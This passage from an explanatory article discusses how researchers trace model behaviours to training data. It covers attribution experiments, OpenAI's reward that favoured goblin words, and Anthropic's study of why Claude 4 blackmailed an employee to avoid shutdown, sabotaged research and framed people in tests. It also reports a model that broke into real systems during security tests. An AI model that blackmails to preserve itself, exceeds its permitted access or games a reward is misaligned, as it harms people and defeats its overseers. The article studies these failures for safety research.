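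For most habits other than refusal, removing the examples picked out by attribution methods worked no better than removing random ones, and often worse. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model use such wording less often. One method did reduce references to ethical frameworks, but the resulting model had barely learned to act as an assistant. Even with the bold markers deleted from the training data, the model used bold as often as before, although that result is odd enough that the experiment needs repeating.

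The methods themselves were not useless. Rosser and Lee also mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, which produced emergent misalignment, and removed half of the mixture with each method:

| Method for choosing 6,000 examples to remove | Share of harmful examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random | 50% | 13.9% |
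| Influence function | 71% | 12.2% |
| Activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Trained probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model as judge | 97% | 0.0% |

Here a language model judge that read the examples did best, and influence functions were barely better than chance. This is nearly the reverse of the career advice result, where influence scores beat a safety classifier. But every example in the career advice dataset was harmful, so a judge had much less to separate. In a mixed dataset, the task is mostly to tell harmful examples from harmless ones, which a language model can do by reading them.

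### What may explain the difference

The removals probably failed because the base model already had most of the habits. The last part of Olmo 3's pretraining includes instruction data, so the model has seen plenty of text written by assistants. When Rosser and Lee fine-tuned it only on coding or reasoning problems, all the habits except refusal appeared to some extent, including the liberal lean. For some habits, starting the base model's reasoning with the word "Okay" closed the gap with the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning seems to bring out the habits by making the model act as an assistant more consistently.

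As in the earlier example with two changes to a pipeline, either kind of data is enough to produce the habit. Removing a tenth of the fine-tuning examples can't have much effect on a habit that the other nine-tenths, or even a set of coding problems, would also bring out. Removal worked for behaviours that were nearly absent before the relevant training. OLMo 2 refused the harmful requests before DPO, and Paulo and colleagues' model gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time before it was trained on bad advice. Refusal fits the same pattern, since training on coding or reasoning problems did not increase it.

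The model's habit of telling users that their feelings are valid is harder to explain. Rosser and Lee's tests suggest that fine-tuning taught it, but removing examples still didn't get rid of it. Removal worked somewhat better when they started from an earlier checkpoint, before training on the late pretraining data. The remaining signal may be spread thinly over many examples that look irrelevant, as in subliminal learning.

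The test was also fairly weak, because only 49% of the fine-tuned model's responses were usable answers from an assistant, compared with 98% for the released Olmo 3. A small change in one behaviour would be hard to see in a model whose responses often stray from the question.

Another possible explanation is that deletion is the wrong way to use the scores. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to change how often four models decline to answer unanswerable questions. They used influence functions to select 2.5% of the models' fine-tuning examples. Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had small, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the answers in those examples consistently changed the behaviour in the intended direction, and by more than rewriting random examples did.

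Their test on harmful requests with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model shows how large the difference can be. The table gives safety scores on one benchmark, HarmBench, where higher is safer. The selected examples are those that the influence function rated most helpful for refusing:

| Change to 2.5% of the fine-tuning data | Selected examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 82.5% | 80.6% |
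| Rewrite their answers to comply with requests | 41.6% | 63.1% |

The unchanged model scored 84.1%. Rewriting random examples lowered this by 21 points, which means much of the effect comes from the new answers. Rewriting the examples selected by the influence function lowered it by roughly another 21 points, which suggests that the function identified prompts where changing the answer makes an unusual difference. Deleting the original answers hardly mattered, so these results are not evidence that those answers caused the model's refusals. A successful rewrite may be enough for a developer who wants to change a model, but tracing a cause requires knowing what the original answers did.

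### How to judge an attribution

In November 2026, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, distinguished five claims about training data that need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| These examples contributed | Scores for a stated behaviour and a stated change to the data | Whether the examples would be useful in future training |
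| A certain property explains their contribution | A reading of the examples that also considers rival explanations | Whether the model really depends on that property |
| The relationship holds for new cases | Correct predictions on evidence that played no part in finding it | Whether changing the data would have the predicted effect |
| Changing the data changes the behaviour | A comparison that isolates the change | Whether the proposed explanation was right |
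| The data shaped the model's internal workings | A separately tested account of those workings | Which data to use next |

They also point out that removing a document, slightly changing its weight and replacing part of a mixture are different changes, so an estimate for one does not apply to the others. This fits the results above, because an influence score estimates the effect of a slight change in weight, while most of the tests removed thousands of examples at once.

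Xiao and Aranguri have good evidence that changing the data changed the behaviour. Paulo and colleagues also have good evidence of such a change, but they do not explain it. They had a language model rate the examples for qualities such as wrongness and overconfidence, and the ratings were only moderately related to the examples' influence. Vetter and colleagues found a property that is easy to interpret, villainy, but training on documents with this property did not make the models misaligned.

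Matlin and colleagues use a study of toxicity by Coalson and colleagues to show that it matters whether behaviour is attributed to documents or to tokens. Removing the 10% of documents that influence functions ranked highest lowered a small model's toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half the documents lowered it by 33%, but made the model much worse at predicting text. The influence scores mixed toxic passages with common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. When Coalson and colleagues instead suppressed about 2% of tokens, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10.

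Matlin and colleagues mainly argue that attribution should help developers choose pretraining data. On their view, an attribution method succeeds if it reveals a property of good data that works on new datasets, and if it beats less compute-intensive selection methods given the same total compute. They report no experiments of their own. Their standard is sensible for choosing future data but stricter than necessary for tracing an existing model's behaviour. Someone who wants to know why a chatbot sides with landlords needs the comparison that isolates the change, but not a rule that works on other datasets.

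### From examples to decisions

Attribution scores individual examples. To relate those scores to its decisions about sources, filters and instructions, a company can sum them by source or by stage, provided every example has a record of its source, the filters it passed and the person or model that labelled it. Xiao and Aranguri similarly counted how often each source model's answers appeared among the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs.

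Counting top-ranked examples can miss a source whose influence is spread over many examples. Suppose one source supplies 50,000 examples with an influence of 0.002 each, and another supplies 100 examples with an influence of 0.3 each. A list of the top 100 examples would contain only examples from the second source. But if the effects are additive, the first source has a total influence of 100 and the second has only 30.

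An instruction to labellers changes examples rather than adding them, so its effect needs a different calculation. The estimated effect is the examples' total score with their actual labels minus their total score with the labels people would have given without the instruction. The company can estimate this difference by having people relabel a random sample without the instruction. Luo and colleagues made a similar comparison by scoring the same prompts with original and rewritten answers. With the rewritten answers, examples that had counted against declining to answer counted in favour of it.

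Filters are the hardest case because their effect comes from the documents they dropped, which no ranking of the training data will include. The company therefore has to keep the rejected documents, or at least a random sample, and score those too. This is possible because one can calculate the gradient of the finished model's loss on any text, including text it never trained on. The AA-Score cannot be calculated for rejected documents from its training record, which has no gradients for them.

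However, the sum of the influences can be far from the real effect when a filter drops a large part of the data. In the example with five texts, suppose a filter had rejected another five with opposition scores of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Their influences are −5, −4, −3, −2 and −1, so the estimated effect of restoring them is −15/5 = −3, which would lower the model's opposition from 5 to 2. But the average of all ten texts is 3.5, so the real change is −1.5, half the estimate.

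For removals, the sum instead underestimates the effect. Removing the texts that score 7 and 10 changes the model's opposition by −2.3, but the sum gives −1.4. In this simple model, removing a fraction $p$ of the data has $1/(1-p)$ times the estimated effect. The effect is 11% larger than the estimate when 10% of the data is removed, and twice the estimate when 50% is removed.

There are also interactions, which a sum of separate scores ignores. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a term for them. Write $u_i=H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z_i,\theta)$ and let $u_S$ be the sum of these over a group $S$. The estimated effect of adding the group is then

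$$-\frac1N\nabla\phi^\top u_S+\frac{1}{2N^2}\,u_S^\top H_\phi\,u_S,$$

where $H_\phi$ is the curvature of the behaviour measure. For removing a group, the first term changes sign and the second stays the same. The second term contains a product for every pair of examples, so the effect of two near-copies can differ from twice the effect of one. In six tests with small models, this estimate matched retraining substantially better than the plain sum did.

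This correction would not fix the errors in the rent control example, because the behaviour there is the parameter itself, so $H_\phi$ is zero and the extra term disappears. The error comes from the estimate of how far the parameter moves, which Heo and colleagues leave as a first-order approximation. They argue that correcting this estimate too is unstable for neural networks. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which used 270 retrained models to check its method, likewise warns that influence functions may miss redundancy when only removing a whole group has a measurable effect.

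The first filters for Olmo 3 rejected about 214 billion documents, so a company would have to score a random sample and scale the result up to the whole pool. This works if the average score is large compared with the variation between documents. If the standard deviation is 100 times the average, it takes a sample of about 160,000 documents to bring the standard error down to a quarter of the average.

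Timing is another problem, because a score from the finished model describes a small addition at the end of training, whereas a pretraining filter acts from the beginning and post-training follows. To check the estimate, the company could continue training two copies of a late pretraining checkpoint, one on rejected documents and the other on the same amount of text that passed the filter. It could then put both through the same post-training and compare how often they side with landlords. A difference in the predicted direction, repeated over several seeds, would justify the cost of pretraining a model without the filter. If there is no difference, the filter may still have had an effect earlier in training.

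## Two investigations at AI companies

Most of the experiments described so far used models that researchers had trained for the purpose. In spring 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of tracing a behavior in models it had already released. OpenAI wanted to know why its models kept mentioning goblins, and Anthropic wanted to know why its model Claude blackmailed people in tests.

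### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) starts with the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52%, which did not seem especially alarming at the time.

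The words became more common again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the one named "Nerdy" used a system prompt that asked for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The prompt could explain some of this, since a model told to be playful will presumably use odd metaphors. It does not easily explain why the words became more common from one model to the next. OpenAI had also used reinforcement learning to train its models to adopt the personality, with a reward for Nerdy style. The company used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with these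 words higher, and did so in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

Even a small difference in scores can matter, because reinforcement learning makes answers that score above average more likely. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a prompt. Two mention goblins and score 0.7, and the other six score 0.6. The average is 0.625, so the goblin answers have an advantage of +0.075 and the others −0.025. Over many prompts, training would make mentions of goblins more common. This is a validity error, because OpenAI wanted the reward to measure playfulness and it partly measured vocabulary instead.

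The 76.2% is the share of datasets in which creature answers scored higher, not the size of the difference. If these words had no effect on the reward, creature answers would still score higher in about half of the datasets by chance. OpenAI does not say how many datasets it audited, but the smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with creature answers scoring higher in 16 of them. If the datasets were independent, a count of 16 or more would happen by chance only about 1.3% of the time, so the pattern is probably real.

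It is less clear that the reward favoured the word itself, because answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. OpenAI could have tested this without retraining by replacing "goblin" with a neutral word in the same answers and scoring them again, but it does not report doing so.

### Whether the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only when the model was using the Nerdy prompt, yet users with other settings saw goblins too. The production figures alone don't show that the habit had spread to them. A rise of 175% turns 100 mentions into 275. If Nerdy accounted for two-thirds of those, it would have produced about 183 and everyone else about 92, slightly fewer than the original 100. (The two figures probably describe different models, months apart, so this is only an illustration.)

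Better evidence comes from samples that OpenAI took during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. As creature words became more common with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. For example, if the rate tripled from 1% to 3% with the prompt, it might have tripled from 0.01% to 0.03% without it. The Nerdy reward could have caused this by making the words more likely everywhere, but some other part of training could have done the same.

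OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. The drop is evidence about the effect of the Nerdy prompt, but not about the effect of the training behind it. GPT-5.5 never offered Nerdy, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did.

OpenAI attributes the model's overuse of words like "goblin" and "gremlin" to a feedback loop. Reinforcement learning rewards some playful answers that contain the words, the model writes more of them, and those answers end up in the fine-tuning data, which makes the model even more likely to use the words. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

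This makes the loop plausible, but "many" is hard to interpret without a count from an earlier model's data to compare it with. GPT-5.5 also started training before OpenAI had found the cause, so the same reward may have been part of its reinforcement learning. Either the loop or the reward might have been enough to produce the behavior.

The three main inferences rest on different observations, and each would need its own test:

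| Inference | Observation behind it | Run that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The Nerdy reward made creature words more common | The reward gave them higher scores, and they increased during training | Repeat reinforcement learning without the Nerdy reward |
| The habit spread from Nerdy to other settings | The words increased by a similar proportion without the prompt | Test the model from that same run without the prompt |
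| Reused answers passed the habit to GPT-5.5 | Its fine-tuning data contained many creature words | Repeat its fine-tuning with those answers replaced |

In the notation for stage effects, OpenAI knows $Y(1)$, the rate of goblins with the reward, and has inferred that $Y(0)$, the rate without it, would be lower. None of these runs requires new pretraining, and goblins are easy to count, so the tests would be fairly cheap by OpenAI's standards. The company has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. If goblins become rare in later models, it will be unclear which change was responsible, because OpenAI made both.

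The reward also can't explain why goblins first appeared in the model's answers. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers that a model already writes occasionally, and OpenAI concedes that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1. Still, the reward probably amplified the habit, because it was concentrated in the one personality whose reward favoured the words.

Most habits would be harder to find than this one. *The goblins are the paperclips* points out that OpenAI noticed it only because it involved a single noun that anyone can search for. If a reward made a model slightly more likely to side with landlords, there would be no single word to search for.

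### Why Claude 4 blackmailed people in tests

In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude reads a company's emails while pursuing a goal. It learns that an employee is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Models from several developers blackmailed him, and Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of trials. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* explains that the researchers deliberately left the models no other way to achieve their goals.

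Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

1. The training that was supposed to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless accidentally encouraged such behaviour.
2. Claude generalised badly from other training, such as training for capabilities.
3. Safety training had gaps, and in those gaps Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

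They think the third is largely responsible. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its safety training consisted of ordinary chats. In the blackmail tests, Claude instead acts on its own and uses tools such as email.

One piece of evidence comes from a test about sabotaging cancer research, in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name than when it called the AI Claude. So the safety training seems to have been partly tied to the Claude character. The model still misbehaved quite often as Claude, and the test does not show where that behavior came from.

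A second experiment changed what the model learned about AI before chat training. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about AIs that act in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. They then fine-tuned the model on general chat data and compared it with one that hadn't been trained on the stories. The stories significantly reduced misalignment, although they weren't written about blackmail. With a much larger set of stories and documents about the constitution, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. This is good evidence that text of the kind used in pretraining can change the behaviour even if the later chat data stay the same. Tice and colleagues found much the same with smaller models.

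For the third piece of evidence, the researchers gave the same reinforcement learning to four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had already trained on documents about the constitution. The versions that started out better behaved stayed ahead, though the baseline improved too. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research, adds that misalignment fell only slightly during a scaled-down version of post-training and then levelled off.

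These results count against the first explanation, because misalignment should have risen if safety training had been encouraging it. They provide much less evidence about the second, because both runs concentrated on safety training and left out most of the suspected capability training. Anthropic could test this explanation more directly by measuring blackmail in checkpoints from Claude 4's original run, before and after capability training. Kutasov and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

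### The data that stopped it

The researchers also looked for fine-tuning data that would prevent the behaviour. They averaged Claude Sonnet 4's results over three tests, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime:

| Additional fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Claude resists temptations like those in the tests | about 30 million | 15% |
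| Claude resists them and reasons about its ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| More data of the same kind | about 85 million | 1% |
| Claude advises users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In every training example that produced the 15% result, Claude behaves well in a situation much like the test. The researchers got the better examples by adding instructions to the system prompt, such as to think carefully about the role of AI, and removing them before training. With these instructions, Claude discussed its values in its answers instead of only resisting the temptation. Results were similar when each dataset was limited to 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples does not explain the difference.

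The most surprising data are the advice chats, in which the user, not Claude, faces the dilemma. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to act without waiting for human approval.

Claude wrote this dataset in several steps. It drafted a user's request and then revised it. It answered with extra instructions to follow the constitution, and finally rewrote the answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Kutasov and colleagues repeated the process with one step missing and trained a model on each version:

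| Version of the advice data | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| All steps | about 1% |
| Without revising the requests | 2% |
| Without rewriting the answers | 19% |

The first difference is within the margin of error, but the second is very large. Training on the dataset without the rewriting barely improved on the original model's 22%.

This ablation properly measures a stage effect. Removing the rewriting step raises misalignment by 18 percentage points. Kutasov and colleagues describe the step's effect as a 19-fold reduction, but that ratio depends heavily on the 1% rate with all steps included. If the true rate were 2%, the reduction would be less than tenfold.

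The 18 points also depend on the other steps. For instance, a developer could not use them to predict the effect of rewriting answers written without the extra instructions. Rewriting may also change an answer's tone or length as well as its ethical reasoning, so the ablation shows that the rewriting step mattered but not which of these changes was responsible.

### From a remedy to a cause

The advice data did not exist when Anthropic trained Claude 4. Can their success explain why Claude 4 blackmailed people?

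The absence of the data can be a cause in one sense, because Claude 4 would probably have blackmailed people far less often if Anthropic had included it. A stage effect is exactly this kind of difference. But by that standard, the absence of every effective remedy is a cause. Kutasov and colleagues found that misalignment fell further when they placed an instruction telling Claude to stop at nothing to achieve its goals before well-behaved answers in the training data. The absence of such instructions would therefore also count as a cause of the blackmail, which is implausible.

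OpenAI's temporary fix for GPT-5.5 is a simpler case. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, the company told the model in Codex's system prompt never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The earlier lack of this instruction had not caused the model to talk about goblins.

To find out what produced a behaviour, someone has to vary the suspected source. Anthropic has publicly named one. *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition*, a critical blog post, quotes the company as believing that the blackmail originally came from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The table shows what different training data would do if that were true and if it were false. The last row is invented:

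| Text about evil AI | Advice data | Misalignment if the text is the source | Misalignment if it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 22% | 22% |
| Yes | Yes | 1% | 1% |
| No | No | 4% | 21% |

Anthropic has measured only the first two rows, which are the same either way.

The discussion below the blog post includes two rival explanations for the same results. Claude may have learned from the many stories in which people blackmail each other, and cast itself as the disgruntled employee. Or reinforcement learning may have given it a weak drive for power. In either case, many good examples could have outweighed the original cause. Another participant replies that the positive stories are still useful evidence, because they show that what a model learns before post-training can affect its behaviour afterwards. That is right, but this evidence supports a role for pretraining in general rather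 than for text about evil AI.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) makes the explanation based on human stories more credible. Models trained on stories picked up habits from human characters, such as talking like a pirate when someone is rude. How much they picked up differed clearly between helpful characters and others, such as a saboteur. According to the paper's title, assistants absorb traits from the human characters they resemble. A blackmailer is not much like a helpful assistant, but an AI that handles a company's email resembles an office worker.

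Researchers could help decide between these explanations by removing text about evil AI from one model's pretraining data and stories about human blackmail from another's. Tice and colleagues did something like the first experiment, but they used a small model and did not test for blackmail.

Anthropic's narrower claim, that safety training lacked cases in which Claude acts on its own, fits poorly with the test results. Examples that closely matched the tests lowered misalignment only from 22% to 15% unless they included ethical reasoning, while ordinary chats alone lowered it to about 1%. If the lack of such cases were the main problem, the matching examples should have worked well and the chats should not have.

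In the most direct test of this claim, the researchers added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to the chats they used for reinforcement learning. Claude's results then improved slightly faster, but because the researchers made both changes together, the gain may not have come from the tool definitions. Safety training probably did have a gap, but it seems to have lacked examples of reasoning through a conflict rather than examples of using tools.

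A remedy may also remove a behaviour in one test without removing its cause. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios similar to the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

### A search that found no cause

Anthropic drew a more cautious conclusion in a later case. In September 2026, it published an assessment of incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. One model, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly claimed in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning. It searched for the origin in its production models and training data, going back to the Claude 4 series.

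Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in transcripts from reinforcement learning. These did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training tasks were not directly rewarding biased reasoning. When Anthropic added more alignment tasks to reinforcement learning, biased reasoning became less common on a separate test. The company says that adding these tasks may account for some of the improvement in its newest models. It reports finding no definitive root cause of the problem in Mythos 5 and does not say that too few alignment tasks caused it.

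### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's comparison of reward scores, search GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data or retrain Claude without one of its datasets. They can test released models, but *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model can change while its name stays the same. On 25 September 2026, the Chinese company Xiaomi replaced one of its models with a less repetitive version under the same name. Anyone who had compared the model's answers before and after that date could have wrongly attributed the difference to a change in their own test.

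Outsiders can check parts of both investigations. OpenAI published a command that runs Codex without the instruction about goblins, so users could measure how much that instruction suppressed the habit in GPT-5.5. Kutasov and colleagues published several of their prompts and described how they generated the advice data, so other researchers could try the method on an open model. That would test the remedy but not the explanation for Claude 4's behavior.

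Testing an explanation requires the original data and a way to repeat the training. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes both for its Olmo models, so Goodfire could trace part of the decline in refusals from outside the institute. Nobody outside OpenAI can retrain GPT-5.4 without the Nerdy reward to test the reward's effect.
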